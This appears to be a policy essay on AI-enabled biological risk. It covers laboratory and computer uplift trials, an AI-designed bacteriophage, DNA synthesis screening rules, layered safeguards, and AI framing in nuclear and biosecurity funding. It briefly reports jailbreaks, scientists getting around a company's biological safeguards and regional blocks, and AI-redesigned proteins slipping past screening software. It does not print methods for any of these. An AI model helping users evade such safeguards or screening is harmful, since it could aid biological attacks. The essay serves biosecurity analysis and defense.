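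Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after the trial, when they knew how few people had finished. That makes it weaker evidence than the registered comparison, although other versions of the analysis gave similar pooled estimates.

The trial's success rates are a poor guide to a real attempt. Participants had an easier task than an attacker would, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, and they did the tasks separately without combining them into a single project. But the beginners had only four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture for the models to analyse. A more practised user might have got more help from the models.

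### Wrong advice

The trial did not establish why the models had helped so little. Beginners may have lacked the manual skill for the work, or the models may have given bad advice. To find out, researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) focuses on joining DNA, the only task that the model group completed less often than the internet group.

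Before touching any equipment, participants had to work out which pieces of DNA to use and how to join them, which is computer work that a language model should be good at. Of the 60 people in the model group who asked for materials, the original analysis counted 56 as requesting the right ones. But many of them had also requested several extra pieces, and their notebooks showed that they then used the wrong ones.

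| Model group, DNA task | Original count | After reading the notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had an approach that could work | 56 | 29 |
| Produced the correct DNA | 12 | 12 |
| Success among those whose approach could work | 21% | 41% |

On the original count, nearly everyone had a good plan but most failed in the lab, which fits the view that manual skill is the barrier. About half had plans that could not have worked, according to the new count. Joe Torres, who led the Active Site trial with a colleague from METR, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

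If better advice had given all 60 a workable approach, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have produced the DNA instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful workers, and some of the others would have failed in the lab anyway, as Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge. Even so, better advice could have raised the success rate considerably without anyone becoming more skilful.

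Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They think a new trial could find more uplift. This seems likely, but they are predicting how people will perform from how models perform, and the forecasts for the first trial went wrong in that way.

### Why beginners did better on a computer

Zhang and colleagues published a study in the same month as the laboratory trial, and its result seems to contradict the trial's. They gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments eight sets of difficult tasks, all on a computer. Accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them, roughly three and a half times as high. They describe participants with models as "4.16 times more accurate", but this figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer and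 is larger than the ratio of the success rates.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI models scored 27.7%, novices with only the internet scored 5.1%, and experts without models scored 22.2%. On a similar test about pathogens that could serve as weapons, the scores were 41.3%, 10.4% and 31.0%. The models alone often scored higher than the novices who used them.

These comparisons with experts are less reliable than they appear. Only ten people did the written tests, each answering many questions over two months, while the other 47 did programming tasks. Some participants already had experience testing language models. But the gap is large, and it appeared in seven of the eight task sets.

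Chance alone does not explain the difference between the two studies. The trial's data are compatible with a ratio of at most about 2.6 for completing the core laboratory tasks, while the computer study found a ratio of about 3.4. The models apparently helped more with the written problems than with the laboratory tasks, as there are good reasons to expect.

In the laboratory, beginners had to give the model the relevant facts, which a test question already contains, and spot bad answers themselves. Laboratory projects are also long, and one bad decision can ruin weeks of work, whereas a wrong answer to one test question doesn't affect the others. Suppose a project depends on five independent decisions. If a model gives good advice on each 80% of the time, all five will be right in 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of projects. At 95%, the figure is 77%. A model can therefore score very well on tests even though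 most beginners who use it fail, and a fairly small improvement in its advice could help many more of them succeed.

The internet was probably also a better alternative to the models in the laboratory, where videos could show people what to do. One of Zhang and colleagues' task sets provides some evidence for this. When participants received the most important scientific paper along with the problem, those without models scored 58.2% and those with them scored 53.4%. The models' advantage on the other tasks may therefore have come largely from finding and combining information. The evidence is weak, however, because some participants got incomplete instructions for that task and the models refused some requests.

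The computer study measured knowledge that an attacker would need, and the laboratory trial measured whether beginners could turn it into results. Knowledge can still matter a great deal to someone who already has the manual skills, but neither study compared trained biologists working with and without AI models.

### A virus designed by AI

Biological design tools might let skilled people make something worse than nature has produced, which is the other half of Sandbrink's distinction. Scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research center in California, used two models called Evo to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. The Evo models learn from genetic sequences much as a language model learns from text. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that 16 of the designs became working viruses that killed the bacterium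 *E. coli*.

Earlier design tools had mostly produced single proteins. A genome is harder to design because all its parts have to work together, and these results show that a model can design a working one for at least one simple kind of virus. Doctors might one day use such viruses to treat infections that resist antibiotics.

The viruses cannot infect people. Their genome has only about 5,400 letters, compared with about 30,000 for the virus that causes COVID-19, and the scientists started from a phage that biologists have studied for decades. They tested roughly 300 designs, and about one in twenty worked. That is a good rate for phages, which grow overnight in harmless bacteria. Anyone trying the same with a human virus would have to test each design in human cells or animals. Those tests would not show whether the virus spreads between people, and little data exists from which a model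 could learn to predict this.

The result is therefore much stronger evidence of what design tools may become than of what an attacker could do with them now. It was also the work of experts. The interviewer in RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) calls it a "powerful warning sign", which is fair if the warning is about the direction of progress.

AI agents could narrow the gap between experts and non-experts. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a preliminary brief from the AI industry body Frontier Model Forum, considers agents that plan a project and operate the design tools themselves. The Active Site trial did not test such agents, so its modest results do not apply to them.

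### The companies' judgements in 2026

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers helping people with basic technical training make known weapons, and CB-2 covers helping more capable groups make novel ones. The company treats its strongest models as having reached CB-1. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but wrote that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

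The laboratory trial studied beginners, so it is of little use for judging CB-2, which has to rest on other tests and the opinions of specialists. The reference page *SecureBio* lists automated tests that the nonprofit helped Anthropic build for an earlier model, Mythos Preview. In one, a model has to plan long virology projects from start to finish. Another measures whether a model can design DNA orders that would get past synthesis screening.

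Companies also pay experts to question their models in search of dangerous answers. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who did this, said that a chatbot was "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it", according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). A model that supplies what a user has overlooked reduces one of a beginner's main handicaps. But Relman could tell good suggestions from bad ones, which many participants in the laboratory trial could not do. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers contained publicly available information and did not enable real harm. Public availability is a weak defense, since the models in Zhang and colleagues' study were good at collecting scattered information. The companies may be right that the answers did not enable real harm, but expert questioning cannot establish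 whether they did.

Outsiders have few ways to check the companies' conclusions. SecureBio conducted an external review of one of Anthropic's risk reports. Such reviews are valuable because a reviewer who can see unpublished data and ask follow-up questions can tell the public whether the reasoning holds. However, SecureBio is not fully independent, because it helped write some of the tests. Gryphon Scientific was in a similar position in 2023.

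SecureBio also combines several tests into an index of biological capability. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* shows the index rising clearly from one generation of models to the next. Some newer models score below older ones because they refuse more questions, so a falling score can mean better safeguards rather than less knowledge. Refusals can also change after a model is released. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (SecureBio, 2026) reports that one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of harmless biology questions to 57% in early November. A reader of the essay on the index asked how anyone could show that a higher-scoring model makes a non-expert more dangerous in a real laboratory, which only another laboratory trial could test directly.

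### Waiting for the next trial

By late November 2026 nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of beginners using models from that year. New tests keep appearing. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), released in October, tests how well models plan the joining of DNA, but it checks the plans in a simulator and, by its own account, doesn't measure results at the bench. The best evidence on hands-on uplift is therefore more than a year old, and newer models have partly overcome the mistakes made by the models it covers.

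Money explains little of the delay. METR (2026) puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, compared with about $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions. Skilled people are harder to find than money. The trial took the full attention of four people for more than a year, and someone had to read hundreds of pages of conversations to find where a model had given bad advice.

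Biosecurity specialists have been hardest to replace in this work. AI companies can run a model on thousands of questions overnight, but they needed virologists to write questions whose answers are not online, and people who know laboratory work to design harmless tasks that resemble a dangerous project. The trial also needed biologists who could read a notebook and see that a participant had the right materials but had used the wrong ones. Without these specialists, companies would have had high test scores but no good way to find out how little the models helped beginners in 2025. The next trial needs to be faster, because otherwise models that are new when the planning starts will be old by the time the results come out. METR thinks it could be faster without losing rigor.

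## 2025 and 2026: guarding physical chokepoints or restricting AI models

The virologists who test AI models could also work for DNA suppliers, or for the agencies that write the suppliers' rules. They help AI companies decide which questions a model should refuse, while in DNA synthesis screening they would decide which sequences are dangerous and whether a customer's explanation makes sense. Few people can do either job, so it matters which one prevents more attacks.

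### Restricting what models will do

A company that runs a model can train it to refuse, filter its answers, and watch for accounts that keep rewording a refused question. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers generally combine several layers of defense.

People can still get around these layers. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) mentions that OpenAI offers up to $50,000 to people who find a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably defeats ChatGPT's biological safeguards. It also describes a September 2026 report in which Anthropic disclosed that working scientists had got around its biological safeguards and its blocks on users in certain regions. Anthropic did not claim that the scientists meant harm. Safeguards that obstruct ordinary research give scientists with no harmful intent a reason to evade them, which makes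 it harder to spot the people who are dangerous.

Managed access can reduce this problem. A company could check a vaccine researcher's identity, institution and purpose, then allow her detailed help with a virus that it would deny to a stranger. This system is vulnerable to stolen accounts and dishonest insiders, and honest scientists at small or foreign institutions can have trouble proving who they are.

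Developers can also filter the training data so that a model never learns the most dangerous material. The training data for Evo, the models that designed working bacteriophages, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect people, other animals or plants. Unlike a refusal, this gap in knowledge remains when somebody downloads the model. But a skilled user who has the missing data can train the model on it, and the gap may make the model less useful for medicine.

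The bluntest restriction is to withhold the weights of the most capable models. Publication is irreversible, so a developer has to judge the danger beforehand. A restriction in one country also does little about models from another. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* points out that Chinese developers publish more of their models and have been worse at preventing dangerous biological answers. Open models also have benefits, since outside scientists can study and adapt them without a company's permission.

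Biological design tools are even harder to restrict, because so many are already public. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) recommends filtering these tools' inputs and outputs. Filters could work for a tool on a university's server, but not for a downloaded copy.

### How suppliers screen an order

When a customer orders synthetic DNA or RNA, the supplier's software compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. Harmless microbes share many genes with harmful ones, so a match does not prove that the order is dangerous. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security explained to suppliers that, under the 2024 US framework, they could exempt a matching sequence that posed no known risk.

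If the sequence raises concern, the company investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use, then fills, delays or refuses the order. Records let investigators find out later who bought what, and reports of suspicious orders let them act before an attack.

The 2024 framework initially had the software check stretches of 200 nucleotides, the individual letters of DNA or RNA. Checking shorter stretches makes it harder to slip a dangerous piece past the software, but shorter stretches also match harmless sequences more often, and each match takes up staff time.

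The United States began with voluntary guidance on nucleic acid screening in 2010, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). Biden's AI order later tied screening to federal research funding. In May 2025, an executive order on biological research directed agencies to revise or replace the screening framework, which left suppliers unsure what would follow.

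Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA company, calls the voluntary screening of DNA orders "largely an honor system" in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Screening costs money, slows some orders and occasionally means turning away a customer, who may then buy from a company that doesn't screen. Companies that screen therefore have a commercial reason to want a law requiring their competitors to do the same.

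### The American rules of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. It requires anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, as well as benchtop synthesizers, only from certified suppliers. Benchtop synthesizers are machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. The rules take effect in stages through October 2027.

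The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, sets out the main changes:

| | What the policy requires |
|---|---|
| Sequences | Suppliers check every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) |
| Customers | Suppliers verify who is buying |
| Reports and records | Screeners report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI; suppliers report concerns they cannot resolve and keep records for at least eight years |
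| Benchtop machines | The machine refuses any job that a verified screener has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use |
| Testing | NIST sets the standards and tests suppliers and their software with simulated attacks |
| Penalties | Immediate loss of funding and up to five years without eligibility for more; one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution |

The biggest improvement is that someone other than the supplier checks whether the screening works. In 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by Science, the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy calls the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Esvelt, who bought the DNA for Casagrande's black box, also welcomes the policy but worries that someone could split a dangerous order among several suppliers.

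The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers with both publicly and privately funded customers may screen everyone, but a supplier that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins says the rules for benchtop machines apply only to new ones. The government encourages manufacturers to buy back old machines but does not require it. Gronvall also says scientists have many ways to alter a pathogen without ordering its DNA.

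Only a law could close the gap for private buyers. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening and record-keeping mandatory, as The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports. ChinaTalk observes that the burden would fall mainly on DNA suppliers, so the rule would cost the AI companies little. But leaders of American DNA companies also signed, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) from FAI, whose scholars helped organize the letter. A Senate bill introduced in January would direct the Commerce Department to require screening by all gene synthesis providers, as Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* explains, and the House has its own bill. NTI wants Congress to merge the two and pass the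 result early in 2027.

Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set worldwide targets for 2030. More than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure applies to the suppliers that screen, about 72% of all suppliers would catch a dangerous order (0.8 × 0.9). Someone who tried three suppliers at random would still have about a 63% chance of finding at least one that let it through:

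1 − 0.72³ ≈ 63%

Reporting matters because the attacker may never reach the third supplier if the first one alerts the police when it refuses. Monrad and colleagues also want public information to stay vague enough that an attacker can't tell which suppliers are lax.

### Redesigned proteins and the repair of the software

Screening software looks for sequences that resemble known threats, and AI design tools can change a protein's sequence while trying to preserve its function. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers published a study in Science on whether proteins redesigned this way could get past the software. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* recounts that some did. The researchers ran all the tests on computers and did not show that the redesigned proteins would have been dangerous. Screening companies wrote and distributed fixes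 before the paper appeared.

Software engineers often handle security flaws the same way, repairing them before announcing them. This approach worked here because people who understood the design tools cooperated with people who understood screening. But a repair made for one generation of tools may not work against the next, and somebody has to pay for new tests, check the updates and make sure suppliers install them. The November policy assigns much of this work to NIST, but only "subject to the availability of funding".

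The study is a good argument for intersection work, because specialists who had ignored AI would not have looked for this flaw. The repair also benefits core biosecurity.

### Which attackers each safeguard can stop

In August 2026 RAND published a strategy with nine measures. Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, including through managed access and safeguards for open models. One expands screening of customers and of products that could go into a biological weapon. Three more use early warning, attribution and rapid outbreak response to make an attack less attractive. The last two are monitoring AI use in real time and sharing warning signs among companies, agencies and governments.

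The strategy addresses disasters at least ten times the scale of COVID-19. On RAND's podcast, Steph Guerra, the strategy's lead author, says AI could contribute to such a disaster by helping people acquire a weapon, evade biosecurity controls, or design something not found in nature. Restrictions on models apply to all three, while screening helps mainly once an attacker needs materials.

RAND expects different safeguards to work against different attackers. The table applies that idea to the two approaches and adds detection, which includes tracing an attack to those responsible.

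| | Restrictions on models | Screening of orders and customers | Detection and attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone novice | Useful while the novice depends on a company's model | Useful, since the novice probably has no institution to vouch for the order | Some help, if someone notices and reports the preparations |
| Funded group | Partial, since it can hire experts or adapt an open model | Partial, since it may pass as a legitimate business | Useful, since more people and purchases leave more traces |
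| State program | Weak, since it can train its own model | Weak, since it can make its own DNA | The main deterrent, if leaders fear that others will identify them |
| Anyone with a capable downloaded model | Mostly fails, except for filtered training data | Still works | Still works |
| Attacker who does not use AI | No effect | Still works | Still works |

The bottom two rows show the best argument for guarding materials. A supplier can refuse an order whether the buyer's plan came from Claude, a downloaded model or a library book. Early detection, vaccines, protective equipment and clean air go further because they also help against natural outbreaks. If models like today's best become free to download within a few years, work on materials will stay useful after much of the work on model refusals has lost its value.

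Defenders of restricting models can reasonably reply that many of the people who might try something terrible are probably closer to the first row than the third, and that they tend to use whatever is easiest. A model's refusal can stop them before they contact a supplier. Refusals also cover planning, troubleshooting and methods that require no synthetic DNA, none of which screening can prevent. A few companies can change the safeguards for hundreds of millions of users within days, while the November policy arrived 15 months late and will take almost another year to come into force. Even a safeguard that lasts two years may be worthwhile if governments use that time to improve screening.

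This answer is weaker if the models give novices little help, as the Active Site trial of 2025 found, or if open models are nearly as good as the restricted ones. In either case, the restrictions inconvenience scientists and stop few attackers. The argument is strongest while a new company model can do something dangerous that no open model can yet do.

### If one country acts alone

RAND found that several of its nine measures lose their effectiveness if the United States acts alone. For example, a buyer who fails an American company's DNA synthesis screening may be able to order elsewhere, since ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 34% of the world's providers. Limits on open weights have the same weakness, because anyone can download a model from another country.

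*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that access to the American market could lead foreign suppliers to screen without a treaty. A foreign company that wants to sell to US-funded laboratories has a reason to become certified, but this incentive gives little protection against a company that never intended to sell to them. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have parallel efforts, and ChinaTalk suggests adding screening to the US-China talks, since it is narrow and fairly easy to verify.

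A country can do more by itself to detect and respond to an outbreak. Hospitals and laboratories that notice one early protect the people around them no matter where the attacker bought the materials, though a warning from the country where the outbreak began would give everyone more time.

### What experts think the safeguards are worth

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 experienced forecasters about these risks. Its memo *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* defines the event as a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate of the baseline annual risk was 0.3%. According to the study's abstract, that estimate rose to 1.5% if language models reached several hypothetical abilities. One was matching a top team of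 virologists at troubleshooting experiments.

A constant annual risk of 0.3% adds up to about 3% over ten years, and an annual risk of 1.5% adds up to about 14%. The experts also considered scenarios in which AI enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesize influenza. According to the institute's summary, combining safeguards on AI models with screening of DNA customers and orders brought the risk back close to the baseline in both scenarios.

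The experts apparently thought that the two approaches together could cancel most of the danger added by AI. They also thought that neither approach would remove the sizeable risk that exists without AI. The estimates are opinions, and nobody can check a forecast of 0.3% against one year's events. Forecasts for the Active Site trial were far too high, so the increase to 1.5% may be as well. Still, the latest models roughly match leading virologists, which was one of the hypothetical abilities.

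### Three layers and the attacker who avoids two

A simple example shows why people who disagree about priorities usually support several safeguards. Suppose model restrictions stop 50% of attempts, synthesis screening stops 80% of those that remain, and detection stops 60% of the rest. If the layers fail independently:

share that gets through = 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 4%

| Layers the attacker can bypass | Share that gets through |
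|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| Model restrictions | 8% |
| Model restrictions and detection | 20% |
| Model restrictions and screening | 40% |
| Screening and detection | 50% |

An attacker with a downloaded model and a supplier that does not screen faces only the detection layer, which raises the chance of success from 4% to 40%. If one attacker in ten can do this, the average chance of success rises to 7.6%, and that tenth accounts for more than half of the successful attacks. A safeguard can therefore perform well on average even if the most capable attackers can bypass it.

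By the same arithmetic, screening that stops 90% of attacks instead of 80% halves the number that get through, and so do model restrictions that stop 75% instead of 50%. But better restrictions would not affect the attacker with a downloaded model. Better screening would cut that attacker's chance of success from 8% to 4%, making up for the loss of model restrictions.

In practice, the layers are not independent. AI that helps someone evade controls could weaken screening while also supplying dangerous knowledge. A company that trains its model to refuse such help therefore protects DNA suppliers too. Suppliers can help AI companies in turn, because an order for dangerous DNA may be the first evidence that someone has misused a model.

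Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* summarizes RAND's case for combining such evidence. One person might query several AI models and then approach several DNA suppliers and equipment sellers. The activity might look ambiguous to each company, and only someone with all the reports would see a pattern. Nobody has yet built the central system needed to combine these reports, and governments would have to decide who may see the data and how to protect innocent customers from suspicion.

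An expert's choice between the two jobs should depend on who else will do the work. AI companies can pay for virologists and have strong reasons to hire them. NIST has to write standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test suppliers in less than a year, without assured funding, and Esvelt expects much more work for biosafety officers at research institutions. Unless Congress provides the money, one more specialist is probably worth more there than at a company that already has a team.

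## 2025 and 2026: AI as an argument for money and political attention

Worry about AI helped get the November 2026 screening policy written, but the policy brought biosecurity political attention without assured funding. Framing work around AI is supposed to bring both. Calls for proposals, lists of awards and government announcements show that it has worked quite differently for the biosecurity and nuclear fields.

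### What nuclear funders asked for

After MacArthur's exit, the Carnegie Corporation of New York was the largest private funder of nuclear policy work. Its *Call for Proposals* (January 2025) invited American research groups to study how emerging technologies affect nuclear risks, especially in outer space, AI, cyberspace and quantum technology. The foundation planned to spend up to $2.5 million and preferred groups it was not already funding. A nuclear group that had lost its main donor therefore had a good reason to include emerging technologies in its work.

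Carnegie Corporation of New York ended up spending more than it had planned. Its *$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025) lists seven grants, only one of which names AI. Under that grant, the Arms Control Association and two partners received $500,000 to write safety recommendations for AI in nuclear operations. Two other grants concern space, and the remaining four deal with emerging technologies in general, including their effect on mobile missile launchers and submarines.

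In April 2025 Carnegie Corporation of New York announced a consortium that pledged up to $10.2 million over two years. The other members were Longview Philanthropy, Founders Pledge, an anonymous donor and PAX sapiens, the organization behind the Open Nuclear Network. Carnegie said its president, Louise Richardson, hoped to attract donors worried about existential threats and emerging technologies, as well as traditional peace funders. The AI framing was aimed partly at other donors, and the press took it up. Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025) introduced the fund by describing nuclear weapons' connections to space and AI.

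Applicants had much more freedom. The consortium's *Call for Proposals* (2025), issued in June, had five subject areas, and AI was one of four examples under one of them. Applicants could seek money to improve crisis communication or train young analysts without mentioning AI. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Second Call for Proposals* (2026) no longer gave technology its own area, and it mentioned AI mainly in a list of fields that could become entangled in a nuclear crisis. The funders expected to announce the second round's results in late fall or winter 2026.

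### What they paid for

The consortium's first grant round drew nearly 500 applications. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) names 12 winners sharing $5.44 million. None of the 12 project titles mentions AI. Carnegie's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026), published the same day, lists 12 separate grants worth about $5.2 million, along with the corporation's own contributions to eight of the consortium's projects.

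The table sorts the seven grants of October 2025, the consortium's 12 and Carnegie's 12 separate ones by their titles and stated purposes.

| Named subject | Grants | Amount | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2 | $0.9 million | 6% |
| AI as a research tool | 1 | $0.45 million | 3% |
| Emerging technologies in general | 5 | $2.4 million | 17% |
| Space | 5 | $2.1 million | 15% |
| Other nuclear work | 18 | $8.1 million | 58% |

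Besides the Arms Control Association's project, the only grant about AI is $400,000 to train nuclear policy specialists in AI. The grant in the second row pays for software that uses AI to simulate how a crisis escalates. Even if all five projects on emerging technologies were entirely about AI, the first three rows would make up only about 27% of the money. Space received more than twice as much as AI.

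AI does not dominate nuclear funding from the field's largest private funder and its partners, despite claims that it now does. Carnegie's January announcement contributed to that impression by promising research on how AI and space are shaping nuclear risks, but only one of its 20 grants had AI as its subject, and that one was for training.

Project titles are an imperfect guide, because a project on crisis management may include a good deal about AI. A list of winners also doesn't show how much the other applicants emphasized AI. The consortium released an analysis of the applicants along with the awards, and it would be interesting to know whether the losing proposals mentioned AI more often than the winning ones. Longview also makes grants outside the consortium, and its *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* gives "particular focus" to the connection between AI and nuclear weapons.

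The larger problem was a lack of money for any subject. Longview says the promising proposals in the first round totaled more than $68 million, and the consortium funded about 8% of that amount. Since projects could run for up to two years, the rest would have needed at least $31 million a year, roughly as much as one estimate of all private nuclear funding after MacArthur left. Longview itself judged which proposals were promising and is looking for donors, so its total may be too high, but even half of it would leave a lot of work unfunded.

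### Whether any of it was new

The consortium's pledge is about $5 million a year, a third of what MacArthur used to give. The members might have spent much of the pledged money on nuclear projects even without a consortium. Carnegie, Longview and Founders Pledge already supported nuclear work, and Open Nuclear Network's *PAX sapiens joins new philanthropic consortium to reduce nuclear risks* says that each funder keeps full control over its own grants, with matching money for proposals that several of them support.

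The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish funder that joined for the second round, is a clearer newcomer. *GCF joins Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* lists military uses of AI alongside weapons of mass destruction among the risks the foundation wants to reduce. That fits Richardson's hope, though the foundation might have joined for the nuclear risks alone.

There is slightly better evidence that worry about AI can bring in money for core nuclear work. Founders Pledge's *Reducing global catastrophic risks* reports $10.8 million in contributions to its program in 2025, with 277% growth in giving over the year before. One donor, Jean-Baptiste Rudelle, said he gave because advanced AI and geopolitical tension made this decade decisive. The program then spent $250,000 on a dialogue between American, Russian and Chinese experts about nuclear weapons and other catastrophic risks, and $400,000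 on research on how to end a nuclear war once it has begun. It also funded journalism about AI and policy work on AI and biosecurity.

A donor who gives because of AI may therefore fund diplomacy that would be worthwhile even without AI. One testimonial chosen by the charity can't show how often this happens.

Governments still fund some nuclear work for older reasons. In December 2025, the US National Nuclear Security Administration gave a group of universities and national laboratories $25 million over five years for nuclear science and security research, citing the need for basic science and future employees (NNSA, 2025). The grant's $5 million a year about equals the consortium's whole annual pledge. But it trains people to work for the government's nuclear programs, and it does not replace independent analysts who might criticize those programs.

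### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

AI framing has attracted far more money in biosecurity. On 24 October 2026 the British government announced about £600 million for AI-related security, research and industry. The largest part goes to biosecurity, according to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*. This National AI Biosecurity Initiative includes £100 million for a new laboratory and £65 million for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures, according to WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026).

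The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* reprints what appears to be the government's own description of the laboratory. The laboratory will be an independent nonprofit that works with the public health, animal health and defense science agencies. Its first tasks are to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments.

| Contributor | Amount | What it provides |
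|---|---|---|
| British government, for the laboratory | £100 million | Public funding |
| British government, for the rest of the initiative | £65 million | Surveillance and countermeasures for priority pathogens |
| OpenAI | £100 million | Computing power, model credits and access to its most capable relevant models |
| Anthropic | Up to £100 million | Model credits, access and technical support |

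Almost all of the public money serves core biosecurity work, since outbreak detection and vaccine development were goals long before ChatGPT. AI is a new method for the laboratory, but seems to be mainly a label in the £65 million part. Whether all £165 million adds to total biosecurity spending will depend on later budgets, since a government can announce one program while quietly letting another shrink.

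The companies' £200 million in credits is harder to value, because the laboratory can spend it only on those companies' models. If the laboratory would otherwise have spent £40 million of its own money on AI models, the credits would free that £40 million for scientists and equipment. The other £160 million would pay for extra queries that the laboratory would not have bought itself. These may be useful, but the credits cannot pay for a virologist or a sequencing machine. It would therefore be misleading to add the credits to the laboratory's other funding and call it a £300 million laboratory.

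Britain had made a much larger commitment 16 months earlier. Ngày Nay's *Chính phủ Anh đầu tư 1 tỷ bảng*, a Vietnamese report, describes the £1 billion National Biosecurity Centre in Surrey, which the government justified by citing future pandemics and dangerous animal diseases. Its funding is six times that of the AI initiative, so a biosecurity project could win a large sum without citing AI. However, the centre will not open until 2033 or 2034, and the AI argument may have helped most in winning support for work that has to happen before then.

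### Attention without a budget

In the United States, framing biosecurity as an AI issue has produced rules more than money. The biosecurity section of the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for binding screening requirements for federally funded institutions and a way for DNA suppliers to share information about suspicious customers. The plan also called for continued government testing of AI models for national security risks. It could not provide funding, which has to come from Congress, but it made synthesis screening part of the new president's own AI policy. The November 2026 policy carried out its main recommendation.

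The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a panel of former officials and politicians, published a list of 15 technology priorities in 2021, including better vaccines and protective equipment, and has since added AI as the sixteenth. A member of Congress who opens the document because of AI may pay more attention to the other 15, which are core biodefense work, but those priorities would still be far from receiving an appropriation.

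The Nuclear Threat Initiative used its exercise at the Munich Security Conference to draw senior officials' attention to AI and biology. It had been running outbreak exercises in Munich since 2019, so it already had an audience for the new subject. Such an exercise can show officials which agency they would call first, but it is very hard to trace a later budget decision back to one.

Private biosecurity money might follow a different pattern from Britain's. To find out, someone would have to sort the grants of Coefficient Giving, which many smaller groups depend on, and Sentinel Bio, a grantmaker concerned with catastrophic pandemics, into core and intersection work. Nobody seems to have published such a breakdown.

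### What the argument can cost

Funders who ask for work on a danger give applicants a reason to exaggerate it. In Carnegie Corporation of New York's *How Are Modern Technologies Affecting Nuclear Risks?* (2025), two of its grantees, Zia Mian and Alexander Glaser of Princeton University, say they see little evidence that new technology has significantly changed any state's nuclear strategy in the past ten years. They blame "boosterism" and "over-promising" for many of the claims about its effects. Carnegie gave their program $500,000 anyway. Funding people who doubt a call's premise is probably a funder's best protection against exaggeration. The grants also addressed a real gap. Julia Berghofer of the European Leadership Network, which shares one of them, still finds few people who know both fields.

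Experiments can test claims about AI and biosecurity, and may show that they were exaggerated. Suppose a group had asked for money for outbreak detection in 2023 because chatbots would soon let beginners make pandemic viruses. The Active Site trial, which found that AI gave beginners no clear benefit in the laboratory, would have weakened the group's case, even though the detection system was just as useful as before. The trial would have done little to weaken the case of a group that had described AI as one more reason to detect outbreaks early.

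Money and access from AI companies create a different difficulty, because the heads of these companies are among the most prominent people warning about the danger, and their companies also supply models for the defense. TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million* quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman as saying that no company can deal with new biological threats alone, and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis as warning that nuclear and biological risks may soon emerge. The companies are supplying models beyond Britain's laboratory too. The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats* reports more than 15 partnerships with governments, scientists and biosecurity groups.

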